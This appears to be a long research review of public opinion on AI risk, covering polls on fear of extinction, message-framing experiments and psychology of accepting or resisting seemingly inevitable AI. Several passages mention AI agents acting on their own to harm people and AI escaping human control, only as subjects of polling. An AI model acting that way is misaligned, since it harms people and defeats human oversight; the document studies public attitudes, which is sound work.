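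Politico's September poll asked more than 2,000 adults to rate the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance, though one respondent may use "moderate" for 5% and another for 40%. According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), 17% were "almost certain" and 22% saw a very small chance or none. Landymore calls the 17% fatalistic, but their answer does not show that, since Yudkowsky is more certain than most of them and still campaigns for a ban.

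| What respondents had to judge | Poll (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned they are that AI *could* threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The chance that AI *could* destroy humanity | Politico, September | 63% at least moderate, 17% almost certain |
| Whether extinction because of AI is *likely* | The Argument, May–June | 27% likely |
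| Whether everyone *will* die if anybody builds superintelligence | YouGov, May–June | 22% agree, 50% disagree |

The polls differ in sample and date as well as wording, so the table does not isolate the effect of wording. Still, the fall from 73% to 27% is probably too large for differences in sample and date to explain alone. A headline that most Americans "fear extinction" is accurate only if "fear" means worrying about the possibility rather than expecting it.

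In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Why the sample matters

In a probability sample, pollsters choose at random whom to contact, so nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers. The other four surveys in Roser's comparison used online panels that pollsters had recruited at random, mostly by post.

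Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, often in return for small payments. YouGov, which CBS News uses for its polls, recruits its panel this way. The pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people's more heavily so that the sample matches the population. CBS News (2026) describes weighting a May survey by gender, age, race and education, among other things. Weighting can correct for a shortage of older men, but not for people who click through the questions quickly to collect the payment.

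Roser left out opt-in polls for this reason, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Careless answers distort rare beliefs far more than common ones. Suppose that 5% of respondents agree with whatever statement they see. If 3% of the public truly hold a belief, the poll will show

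0.95 × 3% + 5% ≈ 8%,

which is nearly three times the real figure. If 65% truly hold it, the poll will show about 67%. YouGov's finding that 65% think AI is advancing too quickly is therefore fairly safe, and probability surveys have produced almost the same number. Its 22% for the claim that everyone will die is more doubtful and may be too high.

### Did September's news create the worry?

Several of these polls followed alarming news in the second week of September, when Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slower pace. The Politico results appeared on 16 September and the CBS results on 18 September. AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, conducted its interviews from 24 to 28 September. Quinnipiac's results came out on 30 September.

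Earlier polls show about as much worry, so the news did not create it. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. In February, 63% of 5,119 adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The difference is within the AP-NORC poll's margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

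General unease about AI was therefore well established before September. But neither comparison covers fear for human survival, the attitude the news was most likely to change, so part of the 73% could still be a temporary reaction.

### How attitudes differ between countries

Faverio and Kikuchi note that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. Across all 25 countries, the median share of people more concerned than excited was 34%. The share was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

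People in several Asian countries are optimistic about AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 83% in China and 80% in Indonesia said yes, compared with 39% in the United States. GovAI's review of many surveys, *What does the public think about AI?*, similarly reports that people in China and India are often more positive than people in the United States and Britain. Brookings' review, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, adds that opinion in Western countries leans negative, but that many people there hold mixed views.

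Online surveys in countries such as China and India over-represent well-educated city dwellers with internet access, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than their compatriots. The Ipsos question is also about products, and a person may like a translation app but dread superintelligence. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

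These surveys do not compare countries on whether people think AI can be stopped. People in more optimistic countries could be more deterministic about AI, if they welcome it partly because they assume it is coming, or less so, if they trust their governments to direct it.

### How fast people want AI to develop

In the AP-NORC poll, 27% thought the speed of AI development was about right and only 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. Very few people therefore support the accelerationists' call for faster development, whatever they think of the benefits accelerationists promise.

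Most people who want AI development to change prefer slowing it to stopping it. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing development down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference, and adds that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

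In the Politico poll, however, 48% favoured an outright pause. According to Landymore, the alternative was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. People who would have preferred a slower pace had to choose between the two, and many probably chose the pause. Support for the pause was 58% among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44% among Donald Trump's.

Majorities also want AI to be regulated. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In June and July, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much.

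Support for caution may be weaker when a poll question presents losing the lead to a foreign rival as a possible result. In a December 2025 poll by Fox News, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option mentioned no downside. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead. Staying at the frontier was preferred by 43% to 35%. Opinion may have changed in the year and a half between the two polls, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

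### Whether people think AI can be stopped

The most direct evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that closely matches the usual meaning of superintelligence, then said how they thought it would come about, if at all. Two thirds (67%) expected somebody to develop it, 23% expected something to prevent it, and 11% were unsure. For "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, 75% expected development and 15% prevention.

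The 67% who expected somebody to develop superhuman AI is a rough upper limit on how many thought it was unstoppable. Anyone who thinks so must expect development, but so would someone who believes that governments could stop it and will fail to act. The description may have raised the figure, because it included Meta's and OpenAI's stated intention to build superhuman AI. Those who expected prevention included both people who thought the technology would fall short and people who thought the government would step in.

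Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they could identify what AI systems can already do. Among high scorers, 77% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 59% expected it, which was below the average for all respondents, and 36% expected its development to be prevented.

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how much control they had over whether AI plays a part in their own lives. 57% said not too much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* adds that 61% wanted more control, up six points since 2024, and that only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. The question measures personal control over everyday AI, while fatalism about superhuman AI also depends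 on what people think governments and large groups can do. A worker may be unable to refuse software that an employer installs, for example, and still believe that Congress could ban superintelligence.

Most other evidence is weaker still:

- RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes Americans as seeing AI's expansion "as all but inevitable" while discussing an Ipsos poll in which 63% said that AI products made them nervous. Expecting AI products to spread is very different from thinking that nobody can prevent superintelligence.
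- In the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. That is a forecast of a date, and it leaves open whether people could change it.
- In a reader poll on the website Live Science, 30% said that it was too late. Readers chose for themselves whether to take part, so the result describes only those who did.
- Psychologists have developed questionnaires on attitudes to AI. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, for example, gives separate scores for positive and negative attitudes, but none for perceived inevitability.

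Ortutay and Sanders quote three people whose views differ in ways the missing questions might reveal. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said of AI. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, thought that such technology "progresses fast on its own" once it gets going, which is something like determinism, but the speed did not bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was deeply worried about children but wanted regulation, and she rejected the argument that Americans must do whatever China does. A question about concern alone would put Stewart in the same group as Theusch, even though she does not share his sense of powerlessness.

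### Worried people who still want limits

Many Americans expect superhuman AI and object to it at the same time. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. Since 67% expected somebody to develop it, the two groups must overlap by at least

67% + 64% − 100% = 31%.

Among people with high knowledge scores, 77% expected superhuman AI and 72% objected to it, so by the same calculation at least 49% did both. Many people therefore think that superhuman AI is coming and have not accepted it. Just under two thirds of the whole sample supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

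People who want limits on AI may still be fatalistic about it. Pollsters asked what companies or governments *should* do, and a person who is sure that nobody will slow AI down can still answer that somebody should. Most Americans also doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, as discussed later in relation to trust. The evidence is strong that most people have not come to accept rapid AI development, but much weaker on whether they privately think it can't be slowed.

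One result does look like resignation. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought that extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. According to Jain, a quarter of the electorate thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who expect extinction. Some may see no point in voting on something they think nobody can change. Others may think that extinction is a century away, may care more about paying rent, or may never have considered the question before a pollster asked. An issue can also matter a great deal to someone without being one of their top two, so the result does not show that these voters "don't care", as the title of the piece claims.

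Other changes in opinion fit resistance better than resignation. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People usually get angry when they think someone could have acted differently. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and identified five groups close to taking civic action on AI. However, the foundation wants to mobilise the public, and people often tell pollsters they will do more than they do.

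In February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and by June and July 61% did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people both times, and their answers moved by about as much, so a change in who took part does not explain the rise. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not grow. People became more willing to oppose something specific without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. They may also have seen that opposition could work, since a town can refuse a building permit for a data centre, even though no single town can halt superintelligence. In the first quarter of 2026, developers cancelled a record number of data centres amid local resistance, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

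## Do hopeful or frightening messages about AI change people's opinions?

Messages about AI change what people tell researchers a few minutes later, usually by a modest amount. In the most complete comparison, a frightening article had about twice the effect of a hopeful one. Researchers don't know how long these changes last. Polls cannot show whether messages cause worry, because people who already worry about AI may seek out worrying news. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning the messages people read.

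### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the versions would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential risks, another five about present harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group read none.

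Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and what impact they would have if they happened. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on each scale.

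| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

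The figures in bold stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, three or four of the 69 hypotheses they registered in advance would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the headlines had no effect.

If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the last four rows would contain negative numbers. The only negative number is from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The estimate and p-value from Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

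The headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The question also covered whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and the polls on extinction showed that many more people accept that AI could do something than that it will. Even after reading about extinction, participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

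Institutions could still be distracted. A regulator with a small staff may neglect biased hiring software to work on superintelligence, even if the public cares about bias as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between institutions and the public. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have left documented harms less visible, a claim that an experiment on newspaper readers cannot test.

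### Longer messages

Very short messages do little to change opinions. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave people a hopeful sentence (according to some, AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems), a frightening one (AI could end humanity) or neither. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the frightening one.

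In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in a stronger test. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read one of similar length about dangers in the same areas, such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write well. A control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's future effects on a seven-point scale. The hopeful article raised the average by 0.40 points, and the frightening one lowered it by 0.80. The frightening article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the hopeful one did not reduce it. People can apparently become more hopeful about AI and still want rules for it. Each article combined several claims, so the experiment cannot show which of them people responded to.

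Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people read real articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the 97 Americans whose answers they analysed had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was 147,324, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, and even a small change can have a very large one. The evidence that readers became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive, although such articles are mostly about that fear.

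The result on safety testing is less certain than the result on society. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues did not compare the change with the change among people who had read something neutral.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

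The participants chose to attend, and there was no control group. The question also asked what would happen if nobody impeded AI development. A higher answer therefore shows a stronger belief that unimpeded development would lead to doom, and someone who gave it may have left determined to campaign for a halt.

### Support for regulation or a pause

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

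This method produces a ranking, so it cannot show how much any message would change people's minds. The lowest-ranked theme may still persuade people, and people may misjudge what would move them to act. Each theme had only three messages, so one failure could strongly affect its average, and an unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe also cast some doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

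*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read about existential risk ("x-risk") with different emotional appeals. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether readers thought regulation would work. This is some evidence that people's beliefs about whether a policy will work affect what they want done about AI. The evidence is weaker because the researcher could not assign the feelings themselves. Readers reported their own emotions, and those who felt most afraid may have favoured a pause already.

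Messages about present and future harms need not compete. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who reacted to messages as they heard them. The message that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then turned to catastrophe and what governments could do. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can hold both kinds of concern at once. Focus groups cannot show whether the order mattered, or whether anyone's opinion had changed a week later.

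### Messages about who is in control

Rehak objected to saying that an AI system "acts" or "decides" because such language diverts attention from the organisations behind it. In their main experiment, which is relevant to this objection, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people one of two versions of neutral articles about AI. For example, participants read either that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms.

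The wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for articles on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured "no effect" for 12 of 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings. Rehak may still be right about the effect of reading such language for years, but reading it in one sitting did not lead people to blame the machine instead of its maker.

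Explaining the human role in AI directly seems to affect people's opinions more than changing the verbs used to describe AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people who read how humans choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results were less likely to think that AI runs without humans. In focus groups, some participants who had argued that AI might "take over" seemed reassured after reading that it has no consciousness, and began to describe it as something people can control.

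The survey evidence comes from three experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Participants had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, while a control group went straight to the questions. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which advises campaigners, goes beyond this evidence when it states that separating AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear". The questions closest to fatalism asked whether society, government or companies could reduce bias in AI. A person may be confident that they could and still believe that nobody can stop superintelligence. Reassuring people that AI is not conscious is also factually questionable, because a system does not have to be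 conscious to escape human control.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing the inevitability claim, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried, but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Menon and Zhang varied only the arrival date, and did not include a forecast that the technology would never arrive.

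None of these experiments isolates the effect of describing AI development as a race, or of claiming that advanced AI is inevitable. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the inevitability claim. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI's abilities, costs and risks, then tell one group that companies *will* build AI more capable than humans and another that whether they build it depends on choices by voters, governments and companies.

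An experiment could tell one group that advanced AI will happen and nobody can stop it, and tell a second that it depends on choices. Their opinions might then differ partly because the first message also makes AI sound more probable. To check this, a third group could read that companies will very probably build advanced AI unless governments prevent it. If the first and third groups rate its arrival as equally probable, but the first is less willing to sign a petition, the likely cause is the claim that nobody can stop AI. Researchers could run all three versions with a good outcome and with a bad one, and question everyone again a month later.

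The second round of questions makes such an experiment expensive because it requires more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 therefore takes about 400 people per group. If half the effect has faded after a month, detecting the remaining 0.1 takes about 1,600 per group, plus extra people to replace those who drop out.

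### News and fiction

Researchers have also counted the frames in news coverage. In a small study of three major newspapers and one cable news network for a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev found that most coverage was positive. The two most common frames were "social progress" and "Pandora's box", in which science releases something it cannot control. Chuan and colleagues also found more discussion of benefits than of risks in five American newspapers between 2008 and 2019. Nguyen and Hekman used a computer to sort thousands of stories published by four outlets between 2010 and 2021, and found that risks such as disinformation, surveillance and bias became more prominent over time. Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines from the months after ChatGPT appeared, and found many that promised great things and many that warned of serious danger.

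By these counts, most press coverage of AI was not about doom, at least before the warnings of 2026. But the studies classified coverage by topic, benefit and risk. Articles about new cures and lost jobs can both treat AI as unstoppable, so these studies show little about how often readers encounter that idea.

People who follow technology news have somewhat different opinions about AI from people who don't. In a national online panel, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*) found that using such news predicted changes in support for AI. It also predicted whether people mentioned social progress or Pandora's box when they described AI themselves. In a survey of 1,035 Americans, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (*Artists or art thieves?*, 2024) found that people who followed technology news or watched science fiction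 were more likely to support AI image generators.

If films about murderous machines simply taught people to fear AI, science fiction viewers should be less supportive of it. But these results are correlations, and people who like technology probably both watch the films and use image generators. A panel survey improves on a single survey because researchers know what people thought earlier, but a change such as a new job could still affect both what a person reads and their opinion.

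There is less evidence about fiction itself. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which specialists blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI. One named the Pinocchio story as one of Hollywood's two main plots, citing the android Data from *Star Trek*. These are informed impressions, and the interviews did not involve counting films or testing audiences.

### One message and years of messages

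FrameWorks Institute, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues all questioned people in the same sitting as the message. Their results could understate or overstate the influence of public rhetoric, depending on how fast an effect fades. Suppose that one article a week moves a reader by 0.2 points, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives each week. The total then climbs towards

0.2 / (1 − *r*).

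If half survives, the total never passes 0.4 points, however many years the reader continues. If 90% survives, it approaches 2 points, a large change on a seven-point scale. None of these experiments measured *r*. People also hear both sides in real life, so the effects may partly cancel out.

People in control groups have also heard about AI for years, so an experiment measures only the effect of one more message. That effect could be small even if the first messages they heard had a large one. The Harvard results fit this idea, since people new to the subject changed their opinions most.

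Researchers have also done few experiments on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most contested topic. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4% used survey experiments, and almost none of the studies that collected data covered AGI.

People's opinions of AI may depend more on their own experience than on rhetoric. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with whether they had used a chatbot, how far they trusted science, and whether they preferred precaution to unrestricted innovation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that whether people see AI as a risk or an opportunity depends strongly on how useful they find it, and that their support for legal rules depends largely on whether they think current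 policy goes far enough. Biały and colleagues report that people familiar with AI systems tend to trust them more. In all three cases, cause and effect could run either way, because people who trust AI are also more likely to use it. And by August 2026, Americans who used AI daily were almost as worried about it as everyone else.

Specific events seem to attract more attention than general warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and after that year's statement in which leading scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches show interest, not a change of opinion. The news stories about the deaths were also frightening, but unlike the earlier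 warnings, they were about particular teenagers and a product that many readers' children used.

The 2026 polls also suggest that prominent warnings have a limited effect on public opinion, since the share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly barely changed after September's appeals for a slowdown.

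## Does believing that AI is inevitable or fatal make people accept it, resist it or give up?

People who believe that AI is inevitable may come to like it, resist it, or put up with it because they see no alternative. Psychologists have observed liking and resistance in response to changes such as driving laws and tuition increases, and media scholars have described resignation among people who worry about online privacy. Hardly anyone has tested how people respond to the claim that nobody can stop AI, so predictions rely on these other cases. How people respond to warnings of catastrophe also depends on whether they think anything they do would help.

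### Coming to like what seems likely

Rationalization means coming to like an outcome because it seems unavoidable. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They gave 288 people one of five expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to one for George W. Bush, and asked how desirable each result would be. Republicans rated a Gore win as more desirable if they had read that it was likely, and a Bush win as less desirable if they had read that it was unlikely. Democrats showed the same pattern, although the rise in their ratings of a Bush win narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who supported neither party, ratings did not vary with the forecast.

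In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rising or falling, by a large or a small amount. The more likely a large increase seemed, the less they disliked it. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalize only outcomes that matter to them. If so, a programmer who expects AI to transform the profession is more likely to warm to it than someone who has retired.

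The psychologist Kristin Laurin later found in three field studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), that approval rises again once a change takes effect. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favourably than those surveyed just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers recalled having done a smaller share of their smoking there than they had reported before the ban. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his inauguration than before it, and this tended to be true even of people who had wanted another president.

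The effect varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

The Pew surveys described earlier showed that Americans became much more concerned about AI as chatbots became part of daily life. If rationalization were the main response to AI, opinion should have improved over that period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys about seven uses of AI, including hiring and decisions to release prisoners. Average acceptance fell for five of them, and the share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%.

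These surveys do not refute Laurin, who studied short periods around a fixed date. Years of news about deepfakes and lost jobs could have outweighed any small boost in approval from the arrival of chatbots. But if people tend to like whatever has arrived, the tendency has been too weak to make them like AI.

### Resenting what might still be stopped

Reactance is pushing back against something because it threatens one's freedom. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) argue that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and resent it when it might still fail. They told 76 undergraduates that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect, and others that it would probably take effect but still needed officials' votes. Compared with students who read nothing about a law,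 those told it was certain viewed lower limits more favorably, and those told it was only likely viewed them less favorably. The the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was clear among frequent drivers.

The next experiment concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Americans who read that the United States would certainly introduce the ban said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that the ban had even a small chance of failing said that using a phone at the wheel mattered more. Reading about a ban in India had neither effect, so people were probably not just treating certainty as a sign that the ban was sensible.

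By this reasoning, people told that "AI will certainly take over office work" should resist it less than people told that "AI will probably take over office work unless voters prevent it". Companies that want the public to accept AI therefore have a motive to call it inevitable, and campaigners against AI have a motive to point out any remaining way to stop it.

The experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. By the earlier rule that researchers need about 16/*d*² people per group, groups of 25 can reliably detect only differences of

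√(16/25) = 0.8 standard deviations,

which is a large effect. Small studies that do find something often exaggerate its size.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Kay and colleagues, whose students became more favorable toward a tuition increase that was only 80% likely. This may be because Kay and colleagues compared different probabilities and had no group that heard nothing about tuition. Students may resent any threatened increase, but resent it less as it becomes more likely.

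Laurin and colleagues suggest that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize even when they are certain to take effect, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. Human extinction surely belongs in the same category, so people seem more likely to rationalize AI that does their jobs than AI that kills them.

People also have to notice a restriction before they can resent it. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to think about it. Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that people who take a particular future for granted may not experience it as an external threat. An AI summary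 above search results may therefore provoke less resistance than a manager's order to use a chatbot.

### Going along without liking it

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this "digital resignation", consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. The article proposes a theory about privacy and reports no experiment, but the idea applies easily to AI. An employee who is sure the company will install AI whatever the staff think can save effort by not objecting. Unlike someone who rationalizes the decision, this employee still dislikes the result.

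*Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults in Britain, in which 70% said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to. Yet 42% said they deliberately limited how much they used it. At least 12% (70% + 42% − 100%) must have given both answers, so people can find AI difficult or impossible to avoid altogether and still limit their use.

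### "Adopt AI or be left behind"

People who advise others to adopt AI or be left behind present the future as certain but the choice to adopt AI as still open. Lichtenberg (2026), for example, told workers in *Most of you are rejecting AI* that they were "running out of time" and that their resistance would not slow what was coming. People who hear this may accept AI, resist it or give up.

| Response | Feelings about AI | Use of AI | If the employer makes it optional |
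|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Improve | Rises | They keep using it |
| Resistance | Get worse | Falls | Some begin to use it by choice |
| Resignation | Remain negative | Rises | They stop using it |

Because acceptance and resignation both raise use, a company that counts only how often its staff open a chatbot cannot tell them apart.

Lichtenberg's own figures look more like resistance. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. According to Fortune (2026), these workers are afraid of what will happen if the tools work too well. But workers may also avoid a tool because it is slow or makes mistakes. The survey came from WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use new technology, so it benefits when employers worry that their staff aren't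 using it.

Fortune also mentions an MIT study from the previous year, in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without permission. If workers like tools they chose themselves and avoid those their employer chose, that would fit reactance well, although neither survey tested this explanation.

Telling people how good AI is may make some of them more hostile to it. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), presented at a psychology conference, reports ten studies in which people who thought AI could gain only at humanity's expense were more averse to it, especially when AI was superior. But people who agree that AI is inevitable can still feel differently about it. The caregivers and hospice staff interviewed for *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* took AI's influence on society for granted, but some looked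 forward to it while others were scared.

Pressure to keep up may also affect people's health. *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which a practical understanding of AI seemed to offer some protection. Gallup found that American workers who feared losing their jobs to AI reported more burnout and less satisfaction, and were more likely to want to leave. In most survey waves, only 3% to 4% of workers thought technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Both studies found correlations, and people who are already unhappy at work may worry more about AI.

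### When fear leads to action

The communication scholar Kim Witte developed one of the best-known theories of how people respond to frightening messages, the extended parallel process model. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the process in steps:

1. People judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
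2. If the threat seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. This is a judgement of efficacy.
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger. Someone who is worried about skin cancer starts using sunscreen.
4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They deny the danger, avoid thinking about it or turn against the message.

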